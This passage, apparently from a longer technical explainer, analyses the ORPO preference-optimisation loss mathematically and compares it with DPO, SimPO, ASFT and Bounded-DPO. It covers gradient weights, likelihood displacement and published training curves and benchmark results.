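The other slip concerns the factor $1/(1 - P)$. Hong and colleagues wrote in their preprint that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low. They corrected this to "high" in the version published at EMNLP. The factor is 1.11 at a $P$ of 0.1, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9.

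Both versions add that the factor accelerates learning of the chosen response as its likelihood increases. This is true of $h$ taken alone, but $\delta$ shrinks at the same time. Writing $p$ for the chosen response's likelihood and $q$ for the rejected one's, the product of the two factors on the chosen side is

$$\frac{\delta}{1 - p} = \frac{q}{q + p \, (1 - 2q)}$$

If $q$ is below 0.5, this product falls as $p$ rises. With $q$ fixed at 0.202, it falls from 0.48 at the example's value of $p$ to 0.25 as $p$ approaches 1. The likelihoods that Hong and colleagues recorded stay below about 0.41, so if only the chosen response had become more likely in their runs, the push to raise its likelihood would have weakened. The product rises only if both responses become more likely. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, it is $1/(2(1 - p))$, which grows from 0.54 to 0.84 across the recorded range.

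### When the penalty lowers the rejected response

Adding the SFT gradient gives the update for the full loss. Let $\bar g_w$ and $\bar g_l$ be the gradients of $\log P$ for the chosen and rejected responses. One step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta \, (a \, \bar g_w - b \, \bar g_l)$, where

$$a = 1 + \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 - p}, \qquad b = \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 - q}$$

For the example pair at $\lambda = 0.1$, the chosen gradient has a weight of 1.048 and the rejected gradient has a weight of 0.038. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 1.48 and 0.38.

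These weights do not settle whether the rejected response becomes less likely, because the two gradients overlap and a step towards the chosen response also moves the rejected one. To first order, the rejected response's average log-probability changes by

$$\Delta \log P(y_l) \approx \eta \left( a \, \langle \bar g_w, \bar g_l \rangle - b \, \lVert \bar g_l \rVert^2 \right)$$

The change is negative only if the cosine of the angle between the gradients is small enough:

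$$\cos(\bar g_w, \bar g_l) < \frac{b}{a} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar g_l \rVert}{\lVert \bar g_w \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the gradients have equal length, one step on the example pair lowers the rejected response's probability only when the cosine is below about 0.04 at $\lambda = 0.1$, or 0.26 at $\lambda = 1$. This condition comes from a simple calculation that combines the ORPO paper's gradient with the first-order account of overlap, and is not in the paper.

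The limit also depends on how well the model already ranks the pair:

| Average log-probability (chosen, rejected) | $\delta$ | Weights at $\lambda = 1$ (chosen, rejected) | Cosine limit at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Cosine limit at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6, −1.0 | 0.70 | 1.87, 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| −1.0, −1.0 | 0.50 | 1.79, 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| −1.0, −1.6 | 0.30 | 1.48, 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
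| −1.0, −2.5 | 0.13 | 1.21, 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Even when the model ranks a pair wrongly, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 lowers the probability of the rejected response only if the gradients for the two responses are close to perpendicular. These gradients probably overlap more than that, so the probability of rejected responses should often keep rising at $\lambda = 0.1$ and fall more readily at larger values. Hong and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied $\lambda$.

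The limit changes when the gradients have unequal lengths. In the earlier overlap example, the squared lengths were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5, which gives a cosine of 0.83. If the averaged gradients of the present pair have these values, SFT alone raises the chosen log-probability by 4 and the rejected one by 5, in units of the step size. ORPO raises them by 4.0 and 4.9 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and by about 4.0 each at $\lambda = 1$. The rejected log-probability would fall only if $\lambda$ were above about 4.9.

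The length of a response matters too, because $\bar g$ is an average over tokens. If the gradients of different tokens were unrelated, the average over a response four times as long would be about half as large. A long rejected response would then have a lower cosine limit than a short one, so its probability would be harder to lower.

A rejected response can become more likely and still fall further behind the chosen one. With gradients of equal length, the gap between the two average log-probabilities changes in proportion to $(a + b)(1 - \cos)$, which is never negative. The sum $a + b$ is 1 for SFT alone, 1.09 for ORPO at $\lambda = 0.1$, and 1.86 for ORPO at $\lambda = 1$. On this pair, ORPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ therefore widens the gap about 9% faster per step than SFT does. That difference is small for one step but could become large over thousands.

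The calculation describes one plain gradient step on one pair, whereas real training averages over batches and uses optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's update. Steps on other pairs also change the probabilities of the same responses. If many rejected responses share a fault, their small gradients may add up while the gradients of the varied chosen responses partly cancel. The cosine limit is therefore a better guide to how $\lambda$ changes the balance than to what a whole training run will do.

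### Odds or plain probabilities

A simpler penalty would replace the log odds ratio with the log ratio of the likelihoods, $\log(P(y_w)/P(y_l))$. Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too strongly during SFT, when the model has not yet adapted to the kind of text it should write. To support this, they drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treated them as likelihoods and plotted both log ratios. The log odds ratios spread more widely. They argue that a given gap in likelihood therefore produces a larger log odds ratio, so the model can reach a low loss without an extreme gap.

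The log odds ratio does have a wider spread than the log probability ratio. When the two probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the standard deviations are about 2.57 and 1.41. However, much of the extra spread comes from probabilities near 1, where odds grow without limit. About 59% of uniform draws exceed 0.41, which is roughly the highest likelihood in the recorded training runs. For average log-probabilities between −2.5 and −0.9, the factor $1/(1 - P)$ by which the two gradients differ is only about 1.1 to 1.7.

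The argument holds in this range, but the effect is modest. Suppose the chosen response stays at $P = 0.368$ and training must bring the contrastive loss down to 0.127, which requires a ratio of 7.39. The rejected response must then fall to an average log-probability of −3.0 with the plain ratio, but only to −2.6 with the odds ratio. The difference would be far larger if the chosen response had $P = 0.8$, because the rejected response would have to fall to $P = 0.11$ with the plain ratio but only to $P = 0.35$ with the odds ratio.

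The odds ratio pushes the rejected response down slightly harder than the plain ratio at first, then eases off sooner. At the example pair, it gives the rejected gradient a weight of 0.380 (with $\lambda = 1$), while the plain ratio gives it 0.354. The order reverses once the rejected response falls below about −1.75, and at −3.0 the weights are 0.087 for the odds ratio and 0.119 for the plain ratio. In a training run with each ratio, Hong and colleagues found that the plain ratio drove rejected responses down much faster, so modest differences per step may accumulate.

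The choice matters only because of length normalisation. Without it, a response of only 20 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0 would have a probability $P$ of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. $1 - P$ would then be almost exactly 1, so the odds would be almost equal to the probability and the two penalties would be nearly identical. The odds ratio could matter much more for text in which nearly every token is predictable, such as some code or arithmetic. At an average log-probability of −0.1, $P$ is 0.90 and the factor is about 10.5.

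Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow PO*, give a bound that makes the similarity precise. When the chosen response has the higher likelihood, they show that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} \le -\log \sigma \left( \frac{\log P(y_w) - \log P(y_l)}{1 - P(y_l)} \right)$$

A plot of log odds against $\log P$ shows this. The curve is convex with slope $1/(1 - P)$, so it lies above its tangent at the rejected response, and the log odds ratio is at least as large as the tangent implies. For the example pair, the right-hand side is 0.386, close to the actual loss of 0.361. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the odds-ratio loss resembles a version of DPO with length normalisation and no reference model, in which $\beta$ is $1/(1 - P(y_l))$ instead of a constant. This $\beta$ would stay between about 1.1 and 1.7 in the recorded runs, so a constant of about 1.25 would reproduce much of the penalty's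 behaviour.

### An imitation term inside the penalty

The odds-ratio loss also has an exact decomposition, which Gorbatovski and colleagues derive. With $p$ and $q$ again standing for the two likelihoods, the odds ratio is $p(1 - q)$ divided by $q(1 - p)$. The sigmoid of its logarithm is then

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{p \, (1 - q)}{p \, (1 - q) + q \, (1 - p)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm splits the loss into three terms:

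$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log p - \log(1 - q) + \log \bigl[ p \, (1 - q) + q \, (1 - p) \bigr]$$

The term $-\log p$ is the SFT loss on the chosen response, and $-\log(1 - q)$ applies an unlikelihood penalty, like the one in the work that inspired ORPO, to a whole response. One intermediate line of the published proof omits the minus sign before $\log p$, but the final formula is right.

The last term can be interpreted using two coins, one for each response, that land heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly one coin lands heads. Given that exactly one does, $\sigma(z)$ is the probability that it is the chosen response's coin. The logarithm of a probability can't be positive, so the last term can only reduce the loss.

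It also changes how hard the loss pushes on each response. For the example pair, the contributions are as follows, where a positive push raises the response's log-probability and a negative one lowers it:

| Term | Value | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ | 1.000 | +1.000 | 0 |
| $-\log(1 - q)$ | 0.226 | 0 | −0.253 |
| $\log[p(1-q) + q(1-p)]$ | −0.865 | −0.521 | −0.127 |
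| Total | 0.361 | +0.479 | −0.380 |

The last term cancels about half of the imitation push and makes the push against the rejected response about 50% stronger. When both likelihoods are below 0.5, it always pushes both down, because two coins that rarely land heads are less likely to give exactly one head. It is also why ORPO's penalty need not fade when the rejected response is unlikely. If both responses had an average log-probability of −2.5, the unlikelihood term alone would push the rejected one down with a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.54 for the full odds-ratio loss.

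Gorbatovski and colleagues infer from the decomposition that ORPO's separate SFT term may be redundant, since the penalty already includes an SFT term. They propose running SFT as its own stage and then training on the odds-ratio loss alone, and they hypothesize that this will help.

The algebra gives this idea limited support, because the imitation term inside the penalty does not keep the chosen response likely. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's average log-probability from −1.0 to −3.0 and the rejected response's from −1.6 to −4.0. The chosen response's likelihood falls from 0.37 to 0.05, yet the odds-ratio loss improves from 0.361 to 0.305. The full ORPO loss at $\lambda = 0.1$ worsens from 1.04 to 3.03, almost entirely because of the SFT term. If a developer drops that term, something else has to keep the chosen response likely, such as a good starting model, a small learning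 rate or the fading of $\delta$ as the pair separates.

Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), another one-stage method from 2024, drops the last term of the decomposition instead. Its authors also start from log odds, but they score each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log p - \lambda \bigl[ \log \sigma(\log \text{odds}(y_w)) + \log \sigma(-\log \text{odds}(y_l)) \bigr]$$

The sigmoid of a response's log odds is simply $P$, so this reduces to

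$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1 + \lambda) \log p - \lambda \log(1 - q)$$

In ASFT's loss, the term multiplied by $\lambda$ is ordinary binary cross-entropy for a classifier that should label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. This penalty is never smaller than ORPO's, so a low ASFT loss guarantees a low ORPO loss, but not the reverse. In the example where the probabilities of both responses collapse, ASFT's penalty rises from 1.23 to 3.02.

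Gorbatovski and colleagues call ASFT a pointwise method and ORPO a pairwise one. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, whereas a pointwise loss pushes each score towards its own target, however well the model already ranks the pair. If the rejected response falls to −2.5 while the chosen one stays at −1.0, the weight with which ORPO's penalty pushes the chosen response up drops from 0.48 to 0.21, but ASFT's stays at 1.

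Removing the last term strengthens imitation of the chosen response but makes it harder to lower the probability of the rejected one. At $\lambda = 1$, ASFT gives the example pair weights of 2 for the chosen gradient and 0.25 for the rejected one. If the two gradients have equal length, the rejected response's probability falls only when the cosine between them is below 0.13, half of ORPO's limit.

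### Lambda and beta

ORPO has no counterpart to DPO's $\beta$, so Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by scaling the log odds ratio inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}}^{\beta} = -\log \sigma \left( \beta \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The original loss is the case $\beta = 1$. The gradient becomes $-\beta \, \delta_\beta \, h$, where $\delta_\beta = 1/(1 + \mathrm{OR}^\beta)$ and $\mathrm{OR}$ is the odds ratio.

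The two parameters do different jobs. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the penalty's gradient on every pair, which changes the balance between penalty and imitation. Changing $\beta$ also alters how quickly the penalty loses interest in a pair that the model already ranks correctly. The table shows the push on a pair as a share of the push when the two odds are equal:

| Odds ratio | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
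|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.3 | 96% | 61% | 32% |
| 6.5 | 91% | 27% | 5% |

The larger $\beta$ is, the sooner training shifts from widening the gap on pairs already ranked correctly by a clear margin to pairs that are still close or in the wrong order.

Gorbatovski and colleagues write that the loss aggressively improves the odds ratio as $\beta$ approaches zero. Whether it does depends on the training setup, because $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, which therefore shrinks towards zero. For the example pair, $\beta \, \delta_\beta$ is 0.30 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$. In one-stage training, lowering $\beta$ without raising $\lambda$ would make imitation even more dominant. In their two-stage setup, the odds-ratio loss is the only loss, and they train with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. With a small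 $\beta$, training can then keep pushing up the odds ratio of every pair.

In their searches, the most effective value was between 0.2 and 0.7 for summarisation and instruction-following, but 0.001 and 0.005 for two models trained on mathematics. They also warn that some software uses the name "beta" for the loss weight, which is $\lambda$ in the ORPO paper. Setting this "beta" to 0.1 makes the penalty a tenth as strong on every pair, whereas setting a true $\beta$ to 0.1 would change which pairs the penalty acts on.

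### How ORPO relates to SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), also from 2024, uses the plain likelihood ratio that Hong and colleagues rejected. It has no reference model and no SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma \bigl( \beta \log P(y_w) - \beta \log P(y_l) - \gamma \bigr)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin, which ORPO's penalty lacks. The expression inside the sigmoid is positive only when the chosen response leads by more than $\gamma / \beta$ in average log-probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues set that ratio to 0.5 in one of their setups, following a recommendation in the SimPO paper. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the example pair's lead of 0.6 is just above the target of 0.5, so its loss is still 0.60.

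SimPO can also be read as DPO with an imaginary reference model. Zhao and colleagues suggest interpreting $\gamma$ as the contribution of a reference that scores every chosen response higher than the rejected one by the same amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO behaves as if it had a uniform reference, which gives every token the same probability. With length normalisation, such a reference contributes the same constant to both responses, so the constant cancels.

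Gaikwad (2025) goes further in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* and lists ORPO and SimPO as equivalent. The paper presents Opal, an algorithm that tries to reduce a preference loss to a standard form, and applies it to 33 methods. Opal gives ORPO and SimPO the same form, which differs from DPO's.

Gaikwad defines methods as equivalent if they have the same preference orderings and the same optimal decisions, and states that equivalent methods can have different gradients and converge to different parameters. The grouping is reasonable in this sense because odds always rise with $P$, so $P$ and the odds rank responses in the same order.

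ORPO and SimPO are not algebraically identical, although the paper also says that methods with the same standard form are. Log odds differ from $\log P$ by $-\log(1 - P)$, which varies between responses. With $\beta = 1$ and no margin, a second pair with average log-probabilities of −2.0 and −2.6 has the same SimPO score difference as the original pair, 0.6. Its log odds ratio is 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the original pair.

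Gaikwad's description of ORPO is also a difficulty because it uses odds without length normalisation. Suppose one response has 4 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and another has 8 tokens with an average of −0.8. SimPO scores the longer response higher because it compares the averages. Odds based on the full probabilities would be higher for the shorter response, because its total log-probability is −4.0, compared with −6.4 for the longer one. The two methods rank these responses the same way only if ORPO uses $P$ as Hong and colleagues define it.

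The comparison also covers only the contrastive part of ORPO. SimPO's loss, like the odds-ratio loss alone, can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely, which ORPO's SFT term penalizes. Gaikwad's formula for SimPO also leaves out the target margin, $\gamma$. A developer who switches from ORPO to SimPO therefore changes the weighting of pairs slightly, adds a target margin and removes the SFT term. Removing the SFT term is probably the largest change, since at $\lambda = 0.1$ that term supplies about 95% of the push on the example's chosen response.

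## What happens to the probabilities during training

ORPO makes rejected responses less likely only when $\lambda$ is large enough. At $\lambda = 0.1$, which Hong and colleagues used for the strongest models they released, the probability of the rejected responses did not fall during training. DPO usually lowers it, but often lowers the probability of the chosen responses too. Researchers found both results by recording log-probabilities during training.

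### SFT and ORPO on a small model

In the pilot run behind ORPO, Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M, an open model with 350 million parameters, on only the chosen responses of HH-RLHF. They recorded the average log-probability per token of both the chosen and rejected responses in each batch. Both rose together, from about −2.5 to about −2.2, over roughly 15,000 steps, which corresponds to $P$ rising from 0.08 to 0.11. A 100-token response whose average rises by 0.3 becomes about $10^{13}$ times more probable as a whole. Rejected responses sometimes had a higher log-probability than the chosen ones.

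Unlike the curve Ren and Sutherland recorded over several epochs, the rejected curve does not fall later in training, perhaps because Hong and colleagues trained for less time. If they trained for a single epoch, as they did for their SFT baselines, they measured each batch before the model had trained on it, so the curves show how learning from earlier pairs carries over to new ones.

They then trained the same model on the same dataset with ORPO at $\lambda = 1.0$. The rejected responses became less likely, and the log odds ratio rose from near 0 towards 1.5, an odds ratio of about 4.5. Hong and colleagues describe the curve for the chosen responses as on par with the one from the SFT run. They conclude that ORPO preserves SFT's adaptation to dialogue while the penalty makes unwanted text less likely.

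However, the log-probabilities in the ORPO run lie between about −1.8 and −0.9, well above those in the SFT run. The same untrained model should start at the same level on the same data, so the runs probably differ in some undescribed way, such as how the averages were computed. The ORPO run also has only about half as many steps. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the penalty reversed the direction of the rejected curve, but weak evidence that the chosen responses became as likely as they would have without it.

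### Three values of lambda

A second set of runs used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0:

| $\lambda$ | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises | Does not fall | Stays small |
| 0.5 | Rises | Falls | Widens |
| 1.0 | Falls | Falls | Widens |

The probabilities of the rejected responses behave as the cosine condition predicts. Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the chosen responses' probabilities at $\lambda = 0.1$ to minimising the odds-ratio loss. The SFT term is a more likely cause, because it supplies nearly all of the push on the chosen response at this setting. The paper has no run at $\lambda = 0$, so the curves cannot show whether the small penalty slowed the rise in the rejected responses' probabilities or made hardly any difference.

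Both Mistral models released with the ORPO paper, which scored above Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2, used $\lambda = 0.1$. Their success therefore can't be explained by rejected responses becoming less likely than before training. The penalty may still have helped by limiting how much more likely the rejected responses became as the chosen ones rose in probability. It is also possible that most of the benefit came from imitating the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

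A larger $\lambda$ also changed what the model was good at. On MT-Bench, the model trained with $\lambda = 1.0$ did worse than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.1$ in extraction, mathematics and reasoning, where questions tend to have a definite answer, but better in STEM, humanities and roleplay, where answers are more open-ended. These differences are suggestive at most, because each category has only ten questions and only one model was trained at each setting.

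Hong and colleagues infer that the wider margin made the model adapt too closely to the chosen responses in the training set. This fits poorly with their own curves, which show the chosen responses becoming less likely at $\lambda = 1.0$. The penalty may instead have made useful text less likely. A rejected solution to a mathematics problem may contain many correct steps, and a strong penalty on the whole solution also lowers the probability of those steps. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

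### Replacing the odds ratio with a probability ratio

Hong and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback with a plain probability ratio in place of the odds ratio. The average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly fell below −4 (a $P$ below 0.02). With the odds ratio, the average fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit. The researchers take this as support for the odds ratio.

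The two runs used the same hyperparameters, but there is no sign that the losses were matched in strength. If $\lambda$ was the same and the score had no extra scaling, the plain ratio's penalty would fade more slowly, as in the earlier comparison. With the chosen response at −1.0 and the rejected one at −4.0, the plain ratio pushes the rejected response down about 50% harder than the odds ratio does. The paper's plots of the two ratios also include the plain ratio multiplied by 0.2, and the paper does not specify which scaling the training run used.

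A fairer comparison would tune $\lambda$ separately for each loss, or compare the models when the gap between the two responses is the same. Hong and colleagues also report no benchmark scores for the model trained with the probability ratio, so they have not shown that the lower probabilities made its answers worse.

### A check on mathematics and science problems

The joint rise under SFT also appears in a model 200 times larger. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-Chat to sample 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. SFT on the correct solutions also raised the log-probability of the incorrect ones, and the two log-probabilities stayed close together. SFT on human-written solutions produced a slightly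 larger gap but barely raised the probability of the model's own correct solutions.

DPO on the same pairs separated the two curves but lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions, especially when the model had first gone through SFT on them. To prevent this, Pang and colleagues added an imitation term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

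With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the correct solutions became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The loss has the same general form as ORPO's, except that it keeps the reference model and DPO's summed log-probabilities. They also tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one round of training:

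| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with imitation term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Training on the correct solutions before DPO was less effective than training on them during DPO. On GSM8K, SFT followed by DPO scored almost 13 points below the combined loss, and starting from the SFT model did not change the combined loss's score. This supports keeping the SFT term throughout training, as ORPO does. The combined loss also scored higher than SFT alone, by 7.9 points on GSM8K but only 0.9 on MATH, which suggests that the incorrect solutions were useful.

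The result may not carry over to ORPO's usual data. The model itself wrote most of the solutions in these pairs, so they were already fairly likely before training. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the imitation term is necessary when the responses come from other models, as they do in UltraFeedback. The two solutions in each of their pairs also differ in whether the final answer is right, a much clearer distinction than a judge's preference between two essays.

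### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the preference loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They showed that the chosen response can lose probability even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After brief SFT on the chosen words, they trained three models with DPO on one pair at a time. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average across ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes"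 to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

The cause lies in how a model computes its logits. It represents the prompt as a vector, called a hidden embedding, and takes the inner product of this vector with another vector for each token. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out. Suppose that the first coordinate stands for negation. The difference between "No" and "Never" below is then (0, −1), and one step of size 1 in that direction has the following effect:

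| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.800 | 0.652 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| Yes | (−2, −1) | +1 | 0.150 | 0.333 |

The step improves the DPO objective by making "No" about 43 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times. But the step doesn't account for negation, and "Yes" happens to lie in the direction of the step. In a real model, training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which counteracts the effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if training changed only those vectors, the chosen token could not become less likely.

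For longer responses, they derive a score that measures how similar the hidden embeddings of the two responses are. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition under which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response, but it needs only one forward pass through the data. UltraFeedback pairs were ranked by the score, and models were trained with DPO on groups of 512. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall. Pairs with a high score often had a longer rejected response, which adds more terms to $H_l$. ORPO averages over tokens, so it may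 be less sensitive to this difference in length.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe request twice, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and by a similar amount on held-out prompts. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate by more than the SFT term did.

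Outside such special cases, both probabilities still commonly fall. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both decrease dramatically after DPO. In 2024, developers of a 340-billion-parameter model saw both probabilities drop steadily, even when the chosen responses were high quality. They added a lightly weighted SFT term, and filtered out pairs with poor chosen responses so that the model would not imitate them.

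### Limiting the influence of the rejected response

An alternative to imitation is to cap how much a model can gain by making the rejected response less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. If $m$ is the model's share of the mixture, the loss in the earlier notation is

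$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma \Bigl( \beta \bigl[ \Delta(y_w) - \log \bigl( m \, e^{\Delta(y_l)} + 1 - m \bigr) \bigr] \Bigr)$$

The expression inside the inner logarithm stays above $1 - m$ however far the probability of the rejected response falls. With $m = 0.5$, the rejected response can therefore contribute at most 0.69 to the difference in square brackets.

In the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives a loss of 0.47 both when the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 3, and when they fall by 3 and 8 respectively. Bounded-DPO gives 0.57 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, which is above the starting value of 0.69. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss on a single pair never increases, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1 - m$ of its original probability. The proof does not cover training on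 many pairs that share parameters.

The Bounded-DPO paper compared the methods on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, while Bounded-DPO raised the chosen one and lowered the rejected one. DPO with an imitation term drove the chosen probability towards 100% and the rejected one towards zero, which the paper regards as overfitting. This is roughly the result to expect from the SFT optimum after so many passes over a few hundred pairs.

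Cho and colleagues also argue that the imitation term dominates this combined loss, because at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ it pushes the chosen response's probability up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. That is true if the term is summed over tokens, but Pang and colleagues divide theirs by the length of the response, so for a 200-token solution its push starts at only a tenth of DPO's. Even a fairly weak imitation term seems able to stop the probabilities of chosen responses from falling.

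Better probability curves brought only modest gains in test scores. On IFEval, a test with 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, the small Qwen model scored 23.0 after SFT, 25.3 with DPO, 25.8 with ORPO, 26.0 with DPO plus imitation and 27.2 with Bounded-DPO. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. When a model gets about a fifth of 541 prompts right, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so most of the differences between preference methods could be noise.

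### Whether ORPO's imitation term prevents displacement

The Mistral run at $\lambda = 1.0$ shows that an SFT term does not rule out displacement, since the chosen responses became less likely even as their lead over the rejected ones grew. Razin and colleagues leave ORPO to future work, but their analysis of other losses with an SFT term leads to the same conclusion. They prove that the SFT term never pushes the chosen response's probability down. The probability can still fall if the downward push from the contrastive term outweighs the SFT term's upward push.

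ORPO's loss does limit how far the chosen responses can fall. The odds-ratio loss cannot be negative, so if the average training loss is no higher at the end than at the start, then

$$\overline{\log P}_{\text{end}}(y_w) \ \ge\ \overline{\log P}_{\text{start}}(y_w) - \lambda \, \overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{OR, start}}$$

The bars denote averages over the training pairs. This limit, which DPO lacks, follows from the definition of the loss, though Hong and colleagues do not state it. If the two responses start out about equally likely, the initial odds-ratio loss is about 0.69, so the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall by at most 0.07 per token at $\lambda = 0.1$ and by at most 0.69 at $\lambda = 1.0$.

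At $\lambda = 0.1$, displacement can therefore only be slight. At $\lambda = 1.0$, the limit is loose, because a fall of 0.69 per token reduces the total log-probability of a 200-token response by almost 140. Bounded-DPO has a much tighter limit. With $m = 0.5$, it allows the log-probability of the whole response to fall by 0.69.

It is less clear why the chosen responses fell at all. In the first-order calculation for the earlier example pair at $\lambda = 1$, the chosen response falls only if an SFT step on it would raise the rejected response at least 3.9 times as much as the chosen one. For a pair that the model ranks wrongly, the required ratio is still 1.7. The OPT pilot suggests a smaller ratio, because both responses rose by similar amounts.

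The fall probably comes from something the calculation leaves out, such as large optimiser steps or interference between pairs. Razin and colleagues show in a simplified model that training on other prompts can worsen displacement, even when the preferences do not contradict each other. Recording gradients as well as probabilities during a training run could help distinguish between these explanations.

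### What the curves cannot show

All of these curves track fixed texts from a dataset. At an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, a 300-token response has a probability of about $10^{-130}$, so the model will practically never write that exact text, whether training raises or lowers its probability. The curves matter only to the extent that similar changes affect the answers the model does write. They also measure each token's probability given the preceding words in the dataset, whereas a model answering a user continues from its own words.

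Very different changes in token probabilities can also produce the same average. Suppose that the average log-probability of a 100-token rejected response falls by 0.1 per token, or 10 in total. Each token could have become about 10% less likely, which would barely change what the model writes. The same average would result if only the first token changed and became about 22,000 times less likely, so that the model almost never began its answer that way. Averages across pairs have the same problem, since a flat average can combine large falls for some rejected responses with rises for others.

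Whether the log-probabilities rise or fall is also a poor guide to performance. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model's performance although the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. On ARC-Challenge, DPO beat SFT by three points although it barely made the chosen solutions more likely. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the model became much less safe as its chosen responses became less likely. That fall could equally have meant that the model was refusing in different words, so Razin and colleagues had the trained model respond to the requests and counted how often it refused.

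## Experiments that change or remove the rejected responses

Rejected responses help most when the chosen responses are no better than what the model already writes. Training the model to imitate such chosen responses tends to make it worse, but training it to prefer them over even weaker responses can improve it. When the chosen responses are clearly better than the model's own, imitation alone can provide much of the benefit. Most of these experiments used DPO or other losses, so their results apply to ORPO only by inference.

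### Imitation with and without a penalty

The simplest test is to train on the same pairs with and without the rejected responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by comparing DPO with SFT on the preferred responses. They wanted to know when it helps to use a "negative gradient", their term for explicitly pushing down the probability of some responses.

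The paper's first experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers defined a good response. When shorter responses were always better, DPO shortened the model's responses much more than SFT did. When the best length was the average length in the data, which the starting model already tended to produce, the two methods did about equally well. The negative gradient therefore helped when good responses were improbable at the start. The paper's explanation is that SFT spreads probability over all the preferred responses, while a contrastive loss concentrates it on a few that are already likely, so the same squeezing effect helps the model here.

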